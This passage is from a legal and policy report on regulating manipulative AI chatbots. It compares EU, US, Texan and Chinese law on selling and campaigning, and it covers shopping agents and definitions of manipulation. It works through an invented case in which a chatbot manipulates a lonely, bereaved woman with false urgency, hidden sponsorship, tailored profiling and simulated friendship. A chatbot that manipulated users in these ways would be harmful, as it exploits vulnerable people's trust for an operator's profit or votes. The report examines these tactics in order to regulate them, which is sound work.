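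| Repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision | It raises the programme every evening after she has said no. |
| Making refusal deliberately complicated | It asks five more questions before it accepts her answer. |

The first two would be easy to prove from a chat log. The third and fourth would be harder, because salespeople have always talked this way and a court might hesitate to treat an ordinary sentence like a misleading button. Simulated friendship is not among the six patterns. A chatbot that says it will lie awake worrying about her would break the third rule only if that counted as presenting refusal as a mistake.

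The Commission could add patterns or change existing ones by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block but not amend. Until now only new legislation could change the UCPD's list. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and an outright ban may be one. Sibony and colleagues consider the power too narrow and want the Commission to be able to update the whole list, including practices unrelated to digital design. Their version would be more reliable for regulating chatbots, because the Commission could ban a conversational tactic even if a court had ruled that conversation is not part of an interface.

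### Decisions, vulnerability and personal data

Article 3(3) would write into law the Commission's existing view that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This could matter a great deal for companion apps. If an app's manipulative reply to a user's goodbye kept the user talking, an authority could treat the decision to stay as the distorted decision, even if the user spent nothing. The authority would still have to show that the tactic was misleading, aggressive or manipulative, because legitimate products, such as good films, also hold people's attention.

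Article 5(3) would change who counts as vulnerable. The UCPD refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", while the proposal refers to disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, arguing that exhaustion, money trouble or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them.

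The invented case supports her objection. The woman sleeps badly, lives alone and worries about the rent, and any of these might make her easier to persuade without impairing her judgement. Her father's recent death would probably meet the new test, but a death ten years ago might not. The proposal would still improve on the UCPD's present list, and it could protect some people not covered by the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, such as the recently bereaved.

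Articles 12 and 13 would limit profiling:

- **Advertising.** Traders could not target advertisements by profiling people whom they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or by profiling anyone with sensitive data, such as data about health.
- **Prices.** Traders could not use profiling to set personal prices in a way reasonably likely to cause harm, if they know with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

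The advertising rule would extend the DSA's limits beyond online platforms and partly remove the odd difference between the woman's rights as a customer and as a voter. Her poor sleep is health data, so the operator could no longer use it to target her with a paid recommendation for the programme. If Article 12 follows the DSA, even her explicit consent would not allow this. Her worry about the rent is not sensitive data, so a seller could still use it, subject to the GDPR. A political campaign would need her separate consent to political advertising to use it online.

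According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment would have banned personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities in general. Article 12 does not include that general ban. A chatbot that waited to advertise until an evening when a user sounded lonely would therefore not break Article 12, though it might break Article 10.

Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. That protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason not to find out. A user may also have told a chatbot about her debts and grief. The company would then have that information on its servers, even if no employee had read it, and a court would have to decide whether the company knew she was vulnerable.

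### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits and certain AI interactions. Companies could keep most of these features on but would have to let people turn them off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer's experience.

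Domínguez de Olazábal thinks this leaves too much work to users. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, with companies making the controls tiresome and then blaming the law for the annoyance. Ströbele Romero (2026) also warns in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner, and notes that some limits protect only minors.

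Article 29 of the proposal partly addresses the concern about tiresome controls. It would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter, so a company that hid the off switch would risk a fine. The article does not address the concern about defaults. Most people leave default settings unchanged, and someone lonely enough to depend on a companion app may be the least likely to turn off the features that make it hard to leave.

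Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a company could use the off switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation. It shouldn't be able to, because the proposal makes a breach of the new chapter unfair, and a trader who complies with one article may still breach another. Companies will certainly try the argument, but legislators could rule it out by adding a sentence.

### AI agents that buy for people

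Articles 26 and 27, which would be new to EU consumer law, concern software that can make decisions with legal effect for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would cover both a retailer's own shopping assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. Article 26 would not cover financial services. Article 27 would relax information duties when software acts for both sides.

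The first time people used such an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings, which they could change at any time:

1. They confirm every contract.
2. They confirm only certain contracts, for example those above a maximum price.
3. The agent buys without asking.

Even if the user chose the third setting, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, or any other conflict of interest with the seller, and ask for confirmation. According to Dolejš, Busch says this duty should keep shopping agents from becoming "double agents". Dolejš also notes that the Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work. A fee like the one OpenAI introduced in 2025 for purchases inside ChatGPT might trigger the duty, although merchants pay that fee on completed sales, not for the suggestion.

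The rule should work best when an agent buys in the background, because the user would learn of the conflict of interest before paying. It would probably do less against an agent that persuades the user in conversation. In the ebook experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely reduced the success of a chatbot told to sell, and people who have already made up their minds will confirm the purchase. The rule may have a greater effect on business models. William Fry's lawyers observe that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking the user for confirmation, which gives companies a reason to avoid commissions.

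A chatbot that only recommends the sleep programme and leaves the woman to sign up herself would probably fall outside Article 26. Other rules on subscriptions could help her, because a free trial would become a paid contract only if she expressly agreed. Busch regrets that this rule covers only free trials, since a seller could avoid it by charging €1 for the first month.

### Commission fines and industry's objections

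The Commission currently helps national authorities coordinate consumer cases but cannot enforce the rules itself, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) explains. Under the Digital Fairness Act and a second proposal, on cooperation between consumer authorities, it could investigate the largest cross-border cases and impose fines. A major reason for replacing the directive is that the Commission itself can enforce only rules that apply directly.

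| | Commission cases | Coordinated national cases |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover is unknown |
| For a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, €500 million of it in those countries | €600 million | €20 million, unless national law allows more |

EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) adds that non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU. The Commission expects its proposals to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. That is well above BEUC's minimum figure for the harm, but the two may not be comparable because the Commission's includes the value of people's lost time.

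Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, criticises the extra bureaucracy and wants authorities to enforce existing law more consistently instead. It has a point about enforcement, which the Commission's own review found inadequate. But the proposal is partly meant to fix that, and a short list of banned designs is easier to enforce than a general clause. Businesses would also gain from one text instead of 27 national ones. They probably have a stronger complaint about timing, since EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes 12 months as short for redesigning consumer websites and apps across the EU.

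Industry has also worried about overlapping rules. Before the proposal, the law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that EU laws described dark patterns in different words, such as "deceive", "manipulate" and "materially distort", and that companies risked parallel proceedings. Article 10 reduces this variety by borrowing from the DSA, but it could create a new problem. The DSA would take precedence over the Digital Fairness Act where the two overlap. But the UCPD takes precedence over the DSA's rule on dark patterns, and references to the UCPD would become references to the new Act. Read literally, the two laws could defer to each other, so that neither applied to a marketplace's dark patterns. Legislators will presumably fix this.

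### The same interface in a campaign

According to the European Commission's memorandum, the new digital rules apply only "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C commercial practices". Article 10 protects people's economic behaviour, whereas the DSA's ban on manipulative design protects free and informed decisions of any kind. A shop that showed a false countdown to the end of a sale would break the proposed law, but a political party that showed supporters a false countdown to the end of a fundraising drive would not, because it is not acting as a trader.

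The wider meaning of "transactional decision" would bring some political content under the Digital Fairness Act. If the chatbot stirs up the woman's anger about the hospital so that she keeps talking and sees more advertisements, her decision to stay would count as transactional, and the operator may have distorted it. The Act would not protect her if the chatbot said the same things to win her vote and she would have kept talking anyway.

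Some academics had asked for a broader law. In May 2026, DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* recommended widening the term "commercial practices" to cover every influence, design and interaction that the "citizen-consumer" meets online. Read literally, that could include a political campaign's chatbot, though a party could argue that its chatbot isn't "commercial". The Commission limited its proposal to trade.

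Its political counterpart, the European Democracy Shield of 12 November 2025, is a programme of measures, not a law, and concentrates on foreign interference and disinformation. The Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where the EU and its member states can share warnings, along with a network of fact-checkers, a protocol for large information operations under the DSA, and guidance on AI in elections. These measures may help authorities notice a coordinated campaign sooner. None of them prohibits a domestic party from using a manipulative chatbot, and ignoring the guidance carries no fines.

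Michael McGrath, who presented the Digital Fairness Act with Henna Virkkunen, is the commissioner for both democracy and consumer protection, so the Act and the Shield both fall within his field. Under the Act, the chatbot's operator could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for manipulating the woman into buying the sleep programme. If the operator then used the same software to tell her that the rival candidate had voted to close the hospital, the Shield might provide a fact-checker to correct the claim, but only if someone outside the conversation had heard it.

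## Whether one definition can cover selling and campaigning

The table applies the law in force in December 2026 to the invented case, in which first a seller and then a campaign pay the chatbot's operator. The American columns cover federal law unless they mention the states.

| Technique | Sale, EU | Sale, US | Vote, EU | Vote, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False factual claim | Unlawful: UCPD, Article 6 | Unlawful: FTC Act, deception | Unclear: no general EU ban, and national laws differ | Lawful unless defamatory: First Amendment |
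| Hidden sponsor | Unlawful: UCPD, Article 7 | Unlawful: FTC Act, deception | Unlawful: Political Advertising Regulation, rules on labels | Unclear: sponsor rules for advertisements may not cover a private chat |
| Message tailored to a personal profile | Unclear: GDPR, on consent; UCPD, Article 9, if grief impaired her judgement | Lawful: nothing false and no substantial injury under the FTC Act | Unlawful, at least without her separate consent: Political Advertising Regulation, rules on targeting | Lawful: First Amendment |
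| False urgency | Unlawful: UCPD, Annex I, point 7 | Unlawful: FTC Act, deception | Unclear: national offences may cover only tricks that stop people voting | Unclear: some states ban false statements about how to vote |
| Simulated friendship | Unclear: UCPD, Articles 8 and 9, require a position of power | Unclear: FTC Act, deceptive only if reasonable users believe it | Lawful unless significant harm is likely: AI Act, Article 5 | Lawful: First Amendment |
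| Synthetic voice or face | Unlawful: UCPD, Article 6 | Unlawful: FTC Act, deception | Unlawful without a label: AI Act, Article 50 | Unclear: state deepfake laws differ, and courts have blocked some |

An American seller would break the law with four of the six techniques, while an American campaign would not clearly break it with any. The widest gap concerns false claims. The FTC can act against the lie about heart attacks, but the First Amendment would stop almost any official from acting against the lie about the hospital. Facebook's rules once had a similar gap. The company exempted political advertisements from fact-checking, citing free expression and respect for the democratic process. *Towards Unfair Political Practices Law* (Helberger, Dobber and de Vreese, 2021) describes an open letter in which hundreds of employees asked Facebook to hold political advertisements to the same standard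 as others.

In the EU, the rules on tailored messages protect voters better than customers. In April 2022 the French presidential candidate Éric Zemmour sent thousands of people a text message that led to a page addressed to French Jews. According to Boine's doctoral thesis, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (2025), Zemmour argued that a data broker had listed people interested in antisemitism, not Jewish people. The Political Advertising Regulation now bars online campaigns from using that kind of substitute for sensitive data.

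Simulated friendship is the only technique that is not clearly unlawful in any column. It also most distinguishes chatbots from leaflets and television advertisements, so a common definition of manipulation could matter most for this technique.

### Four definitions

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think it can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. That makes the definition attractive for elections, where a manipulated voter may lose no money.

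The argument for counting only hidden influence as manipulation is that people who notice an influence can weigh it like any other reason, so the decision remains their own. On this view, friends who wave a cocktail in front of someone trying not to drink are tempting her but not manipulating her. Friends who secretly arrange for her to see articles about the calories in alcohol are manipulating her, even if she is later glad she stayed sober. Critics reply that guilt trips are manipulative even when they are open.

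Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, also rejects secrecy as the test. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. He asks whether a secrecy test would require a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets to explain the psychology behind them. Defenders of the test answer that smokers roughly understand what the warnings are for, but would have reason to feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to introduce them.

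The defenders also object to the word "sufficiently", because it requires a judgement about how much reflection a person is owed. Sunstein accepts that it may be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save a hostage. But if that is right, the kidnapper was arguably owed no more reflection than he got, so Sunstein's definition would not count the act as manipulation.

Other philosophers describe manipulation as trickery or pressure. For Robert Noggle, trickery means giving people beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things people have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. In his original account, these ideals are the manipulator's own, so a campaigner who spreads a panic he shares is not manipulating anyone. This account is of little use for a language model, which may have no view about what people should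 fear. Anne Barnhill looks instead at the interests of the person being influenced. Pressure covers nagging and guilt trips, which make refusal unpleasant but still possible.

Boine defines manipulation as using people as a means against themselves. In her example, a company that advertises beauty products to women when they feel most insecure is using them for profit. A public campaign that reaches the same women at the same moment to improve their body image does not use them this way, because its goal is their well-being. She suggests that a financial interest is a good sign that a company is treating people as means.

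Her proposed legal ban mentions neither manipulation nor harm. She omits the first because scholars cannot agree on what it means, and the second because she considers manipulation harmful in itself and its effects are often impossible to measure. It would apply to an AI system if:

1. it used techniques or information "beyond a person's knowledge";
2. this was likely to lead the person to a decision she would not otherwise have made;
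3. the decision served the interests of one of the system's operators.

The second condition comes from the UCPD. The proposal is wider than Boine's definition because it does not require the decision to be bad for the person who makes it.

### Testing the definitions

Three pairs of conversations show where these definitions differ. In each conversation, the woman knows she is talking to a machine and knows who is paying for it.

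- **A moving but true appeal.** To sell the sleep programme, the chatbot tells her about a lorry driver who slept through the night for the first time in years. To win her vote, it tells her about a child whose life the hospital saved.
- **A flood of accurate but selective facts.** The chatbot makes forty true claims in ten minutes. In the sale it leaves out that most customers give up in the first week, and in the campaign that the candidate once voted to cut the hospital's budget.
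- **Simulated friendship.** The chatbot says it will be hurt if she refuses to subscribe, or to vote for the candidate.

| Definition | Moving but true appeal | Flood of selective facts | Simulated friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not covered | Unclear, because she can see the bias but not the missing fact | Not covered |
| Too little reflection | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Covered |
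| Trickery or pressure | Covered only if the emotion is out of proportion | Covered if the overall impression is false | Covered |
| Boine's proposed ban | Not covered | Possibly covered | Covered if she does not know the technique |

The hidden-influence test gets the moving appeals right but misses simulated friendship in both settings. Supporters of the test could say that people who answer a companion app's pleas out of politeness are simply acting for a bad reason. That may be philosophically sound, but it would leave regulators unable to act against one of the most common tactics. The test has a different problem with missing facts. A court that treated omitting the fact about customers giving up as hidden influence would reach much the same result as existing consumer law. But applying the same reasoning to the hospital budget could condemn almost every campaign speech, since candidates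 rarely volunteer their worst votes.

Sunstein's definition deals best with the flood of facts, because forty claims in ten minutes may leave no time to think even if they are all true. But it might wrongly include the moving appeals. That mistake would be tolerable in commerce, because a legislator could give customers a few days to change their minds. It would be serious in politics, because speeches are often meant to move people and nobody can say how much a voter should reflect on a story about a child in hospital.

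Simulated friendship is best described as trickery or pressure, because the chatbot claims a feeling it may not have and uses that claim to make refusal harder. A campaign could object that human volunteers also tell voters they will be heartbroken if their candidate loses. In the other two pairs, the definition is easier to apply to sales than to votes. Medical evidence can show whether a seller has exaggerated the danger of poor sleep, but no such evidence can show how worried a citizen should be about losing a hospital.

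Boine's proposed ban would allow the moving appeals, because the woman knows why she is hearing them. But it would probably cover too much ordinary advertising, because companies routinely test which messages work best, customers seldom know about these tests, and a successful advertisement always serves the advertiser. The condition about the operator's interests would narrow the ban even less in politics, where every vote a campaign wins serves the campaign. Her underlying definition, by contrast, is too narrow. A party that sincerely believed its policies would help insecure or frightened people could exploit their feelings and say that their well-being was its goal.

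All four definitions use words that make sense for both selling and campaigning. But a court applying them to a sale can usually compare what the seller said with the product, the price or the medical evidence. In an election case, it would often have to decide how people ought to feel about a political question, or which facts they ought to hear.

### Texas: a general ban with narrow results

Boine describes a draft of the EU AI Act, leaked in April 2021, that would have banned AI systems that manipulated people, through the design of their choices, into acting, forming an opinion or making a decision to their detriment. That could have covered manipulation of voters as well as customers. The published proposal replaced this with a ban on subliminal techniques. The Commission said that it had considered banning exploitative profiling of voters and consumers, but thought other laws dealt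 with the problem.

Texas passed a law against AI manipulation in 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The section headed "Manipulation of human behavior" in the current text of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. The ban applies in shops, campaigns and private life, but it covers only these results and does not mention any technique.

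This ban would cover a chatbot designed to persuade the woman to vote twice, because voting twice is a crime, but not the sale of the sleep programme or the effort to win her vote. Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, the bill as introduced, also had a section on manipulation "to circumvent informed decision-making". Despite its broad heading, it only prohibited AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices as Texas law already defined them. It might have covered the false claim about heart attacks but probably not the one about the hospital vote. The final law omits the section.

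Several other provisions limit the Texas ban:

- Nobody may interpret the law as imposing a requirement that adversely affects anyone's rights, including free speech.
- Only the attorney general can sue, and companies have 60 days after a warning to correct a violation.
- The law presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise.
- A company is not liable if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, or if it discovers the violation through its own testing.

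The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a company could have corrected but did not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not correct. The 60-day period for correcting violations makes sense for a product that remains on sale. But if a campaign used an unlawful chatbot in the last two months before an election, the vote would be over before the state could sue.

Governor Greg Abbott was unsure how long Texas could enforce the law. In his signing statement, printed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he said that if federal law later prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he would instruct agencies to protect the state's federal funding.

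### China: a ban for emotional chatbots

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). They apply to AI services for the public that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction.

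According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 of the rules prohibits using emotional manipulation or other means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate rights and interests. It also prohibits catering to users excessively, making them emotionally dependent and damaging their real relationships. Article 10 bars providers from designing services to control users' psychology.

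The ban on manipulation does not specify a kind of decision. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read it as covering improper steering of consumer spending and investments. The wording could also cover a vote. The ban would probably apply to the sleep programme, because the chatbot uses the emotional relationship it has built with the woman to make her buy something that does not work. But the same request from a plain shopping assistant would normally fall outside the rules, however manipulative it was.

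The scope was already a problem in the December 2025 draft. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether it covered only AI companions or almost all chatbots. The exclusions in the final text suggest that it is aimed at companions, although many general chatbots can also hold long emotional conversations. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) still find the main concepts and the position of regulated companies unclear. They recommend combining a general definition with examples, and considering a user's mental state when deciding who needs special protection.

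China's ban is a poor model for elections elsewhere. To enforce it, someone has to decide which choices are "unreasonable", and that is easier to judge for a worthless investment than for a vote. The same article also prohibits content that violates "socialist core values" or incites subversion of state power. Officials who also control political speech could easily call an unwelcome opinion unreasonable and blame emotional manipulation for it.

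The fines are small for a large company. Where no other law sets a penalty, they run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations, and can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation harms people's life or health. The authorities can also order the company to stop providing the service.

### Proving manipulation

Any rule covering both selling and campaigning would need a way to establish how a chatbot affected people who each had a different conversation with it. Consumer law requires proof only of a practice's likely effect. A regulator could estimate that effect by giving many volunteers the same chatbot with the same instructions and comparing their decisions with those of a control group.

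Akbulut and colleagues argue that these tests need human participants, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes her mind. Automated tests can count manipulative replies, and simulated users can keep a conversation going, but neither shows reliably how real people would react. Their project required nine studies. A consumer authority could let volunteers spend real money, but an election authority could not check volunteers' ballots and would have to rely on what they said about their voting intentions.

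Investigators would also need to know what the chatbot said. In Texas, the attorney general can demand information after receiving a complaint through an official website. The only information about a system's outputs listed in the law is a "high-level description", but the attorney general can also request other reasonably necessary documents, which could include conversation records. China requires providers to keep network logs and lets users copy or delete their chat histories.

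Letting users copy their conversations is the better model for elections, because a user could give her own record to an investigator without officials collecting thousands of people's political conversations. But she would first have to suspect that something was wrong, so authorities would also need to test chatbots while posing as ordinary users.

Intent is a harder problem when the model learned a technique that nobody chose. The words "intentionally aims" in the Texas law would probably exclude such a case. Boine would treat training, fine-tuning, design and deployment as purposeful acts of the company, which would make it responsible for manipulation that resulted from them, but not for the effects of a security breach or an unauthorised change to the system. She notes that France's data protection authority recommends including a model's most risky foreseeable capabilities when defining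 its purpose. Boine's approach seems fair when the remedy is an order to fix the chatbot. It would be harsh as the basis for criminally convicting a company that had tested its model carefully and found nothing.

Vague wording would cause problems in any system with large fines. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* (2025) criticises the AI Act's imprecise definitions and calls for more precise ones, real-time audits and independent oversight. Boine's solution is to avoid the word "manipulation", which leaves judges to decide what the person knew, an easier question. But precise wording also helps a company design a tactic that stays just outside the definition.

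In the United States, a ban covering every kind of decision would probably fare better in court than one that singled out elections, as the Supreme Court's robocall decision suggests. A campaign could still challenge the broader ban if officials applied it to campaign speech. The Han Kun lawyers describe a Florida case that may help regulators. In a dispute over a companion chatbot, a federal judge declined at an early stage to accept that a language model's output is automatically protected speech. The judge also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That reasoning might support a ban on making a chatbot hard to leave, but it would not support a ban on persuading voters with emotional stories.

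### What a common rule could contain

Legislators could adopt one core definition and set different thresholds for sales and votes. Trickery or pressure would be a sensible core. For a sale, an authority would also have to show that the practice was likely to change an ordinary customer's decision, as the UCPD already requires. For a vote, it might have to show a pattern across many conversations and test results indicating a likely effect. Separate thresholds would avoid a weakness of the AI Act, which applies the same threshold of significant harm to lost savings and changed votes. But an authority would still have to decide when a campaign's true statements added up to a false impression. European courts might accept a narrow power to do this, but American courts almost certainly would not.

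A short list of banned techniques would be easier to enforce. These entries could apply to both sellers and campaigns, and most could be checked against a conversation record:

- concealing who pays for a recommendation
- giving a false deadline or voting date
- imitating a real person's voice or face without permission or a label
- continuing to press someone who has asked to end the conversation
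- claiming that the chatbot will suffer if the user refuses

China already has a version of the fourth rule. Providers there must stop the service promptly when users ask to leave, and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. Most of the rules on the list would not require officials to judge a political argument. The last might still be hard to defend in an American court, because it restricts what a campaign's chatbot may say. The list would also omit flooding people with selective facts, which may turn out to be the most effective technique.

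Disclosure duties would face fewer constitutional obstacles, especially if they required only the sponsor's name. They would give the woman a fact that matters in both conversations. Experiments with shopping chatbots and bank advice suggest that disclosure would change few decisions, so legislators should not expect it alone to stop manipulation. It would still help journalists and rival campaigns find out who was paying for what.

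A duty of loyalty would require a chatbot's operator to put the user's interests before its own, as a lawyer must with a client. The American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed such a duty for companies that people trust with their data. The duty suits a chatbot that has spent a month learning about the woman's health and worries, and it would stop the operator from secretly favouring the programme that paid most. In the campaign, nobody could say with authority which candidate was in her interest. The duty could still forbid the operator from letting either side pay to use her trust in the chatbot. It should not apply to a party's own chatbot that openly asks for votes, since nobody expects it to be impartial.

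Testing before release would address manipulation that a company did not intend. Akbulut and colleagues favour measuring a model's manipulative behaviour as well as its effects, partly because behaviour is what developers can observe most reliably before release. They also suggest that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society, which is a particular concern in elections. China requires a safety assessment before a human-like service launches and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It covers training data, emergencies, complaints and the protection of minors and older people, but the list does not expressly include a test of how the chatbot influences decisions.

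Even if the supplier tests its model honestly, an operator may later instruct the model to sell sleep programmes or win votes by frightening people. The operator would therefore have to test the finished product too. That is reasonable for a company with millions of users, but it could be too expensive for a local party or a small shop.

### The case for separate laws

The interface paper *Defining Online Political Advertising* calls political advertising "fundamentally different" from advertising that tries to influence buying habits, because it can affect whole communities and their laws. This could justify stricter rules, but it also calls for caution, because wrongful action against a campaign could swing an election, as Justice Breyer warned in *Alvarez*.

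A common definition could also weaken the protection that consumers already have. If legislators made it narrow enough to be safe for political speech, sellers could use tactics that are now illegal. Texas's ban, for example, applies to every part of life but covers so few results that it would not protect the woman in either conversation. If legislators instead applied a definition as broad as the UCPD's to campaigns, parties could use it to file complaints against each other with regulators in the last weeks before a vote, as they did in Ohio.

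Helberger and colleagues point out that campaigns increasingly use the same tools and companies as commercial advertisers. They quote Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign, saying that its methods were those of commercial marketing with "fancier names". They argue that citizens and consumers are becoming hard to tell apart, and ask what lawmakers could learn for election law from consumer law's long history of separating persuasion from unfair pressure. This overlap is a good reason to copy some consumer rules, such as those on hidden sponsors, but it does not require the same authority to judge both health claims and candidates' records.

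Separate laws for selling and campaigning would work best if the few rules they shared used the same words. An operator could then follow one rule on hidden payment in all its conversations, even when the subject changed from sleep to politics. Legislators would still have to decide which law applied when a single message both sold and campaigned, for example when a chatbot urged a user to buy a T-shirt to help a candidate save a hospital.
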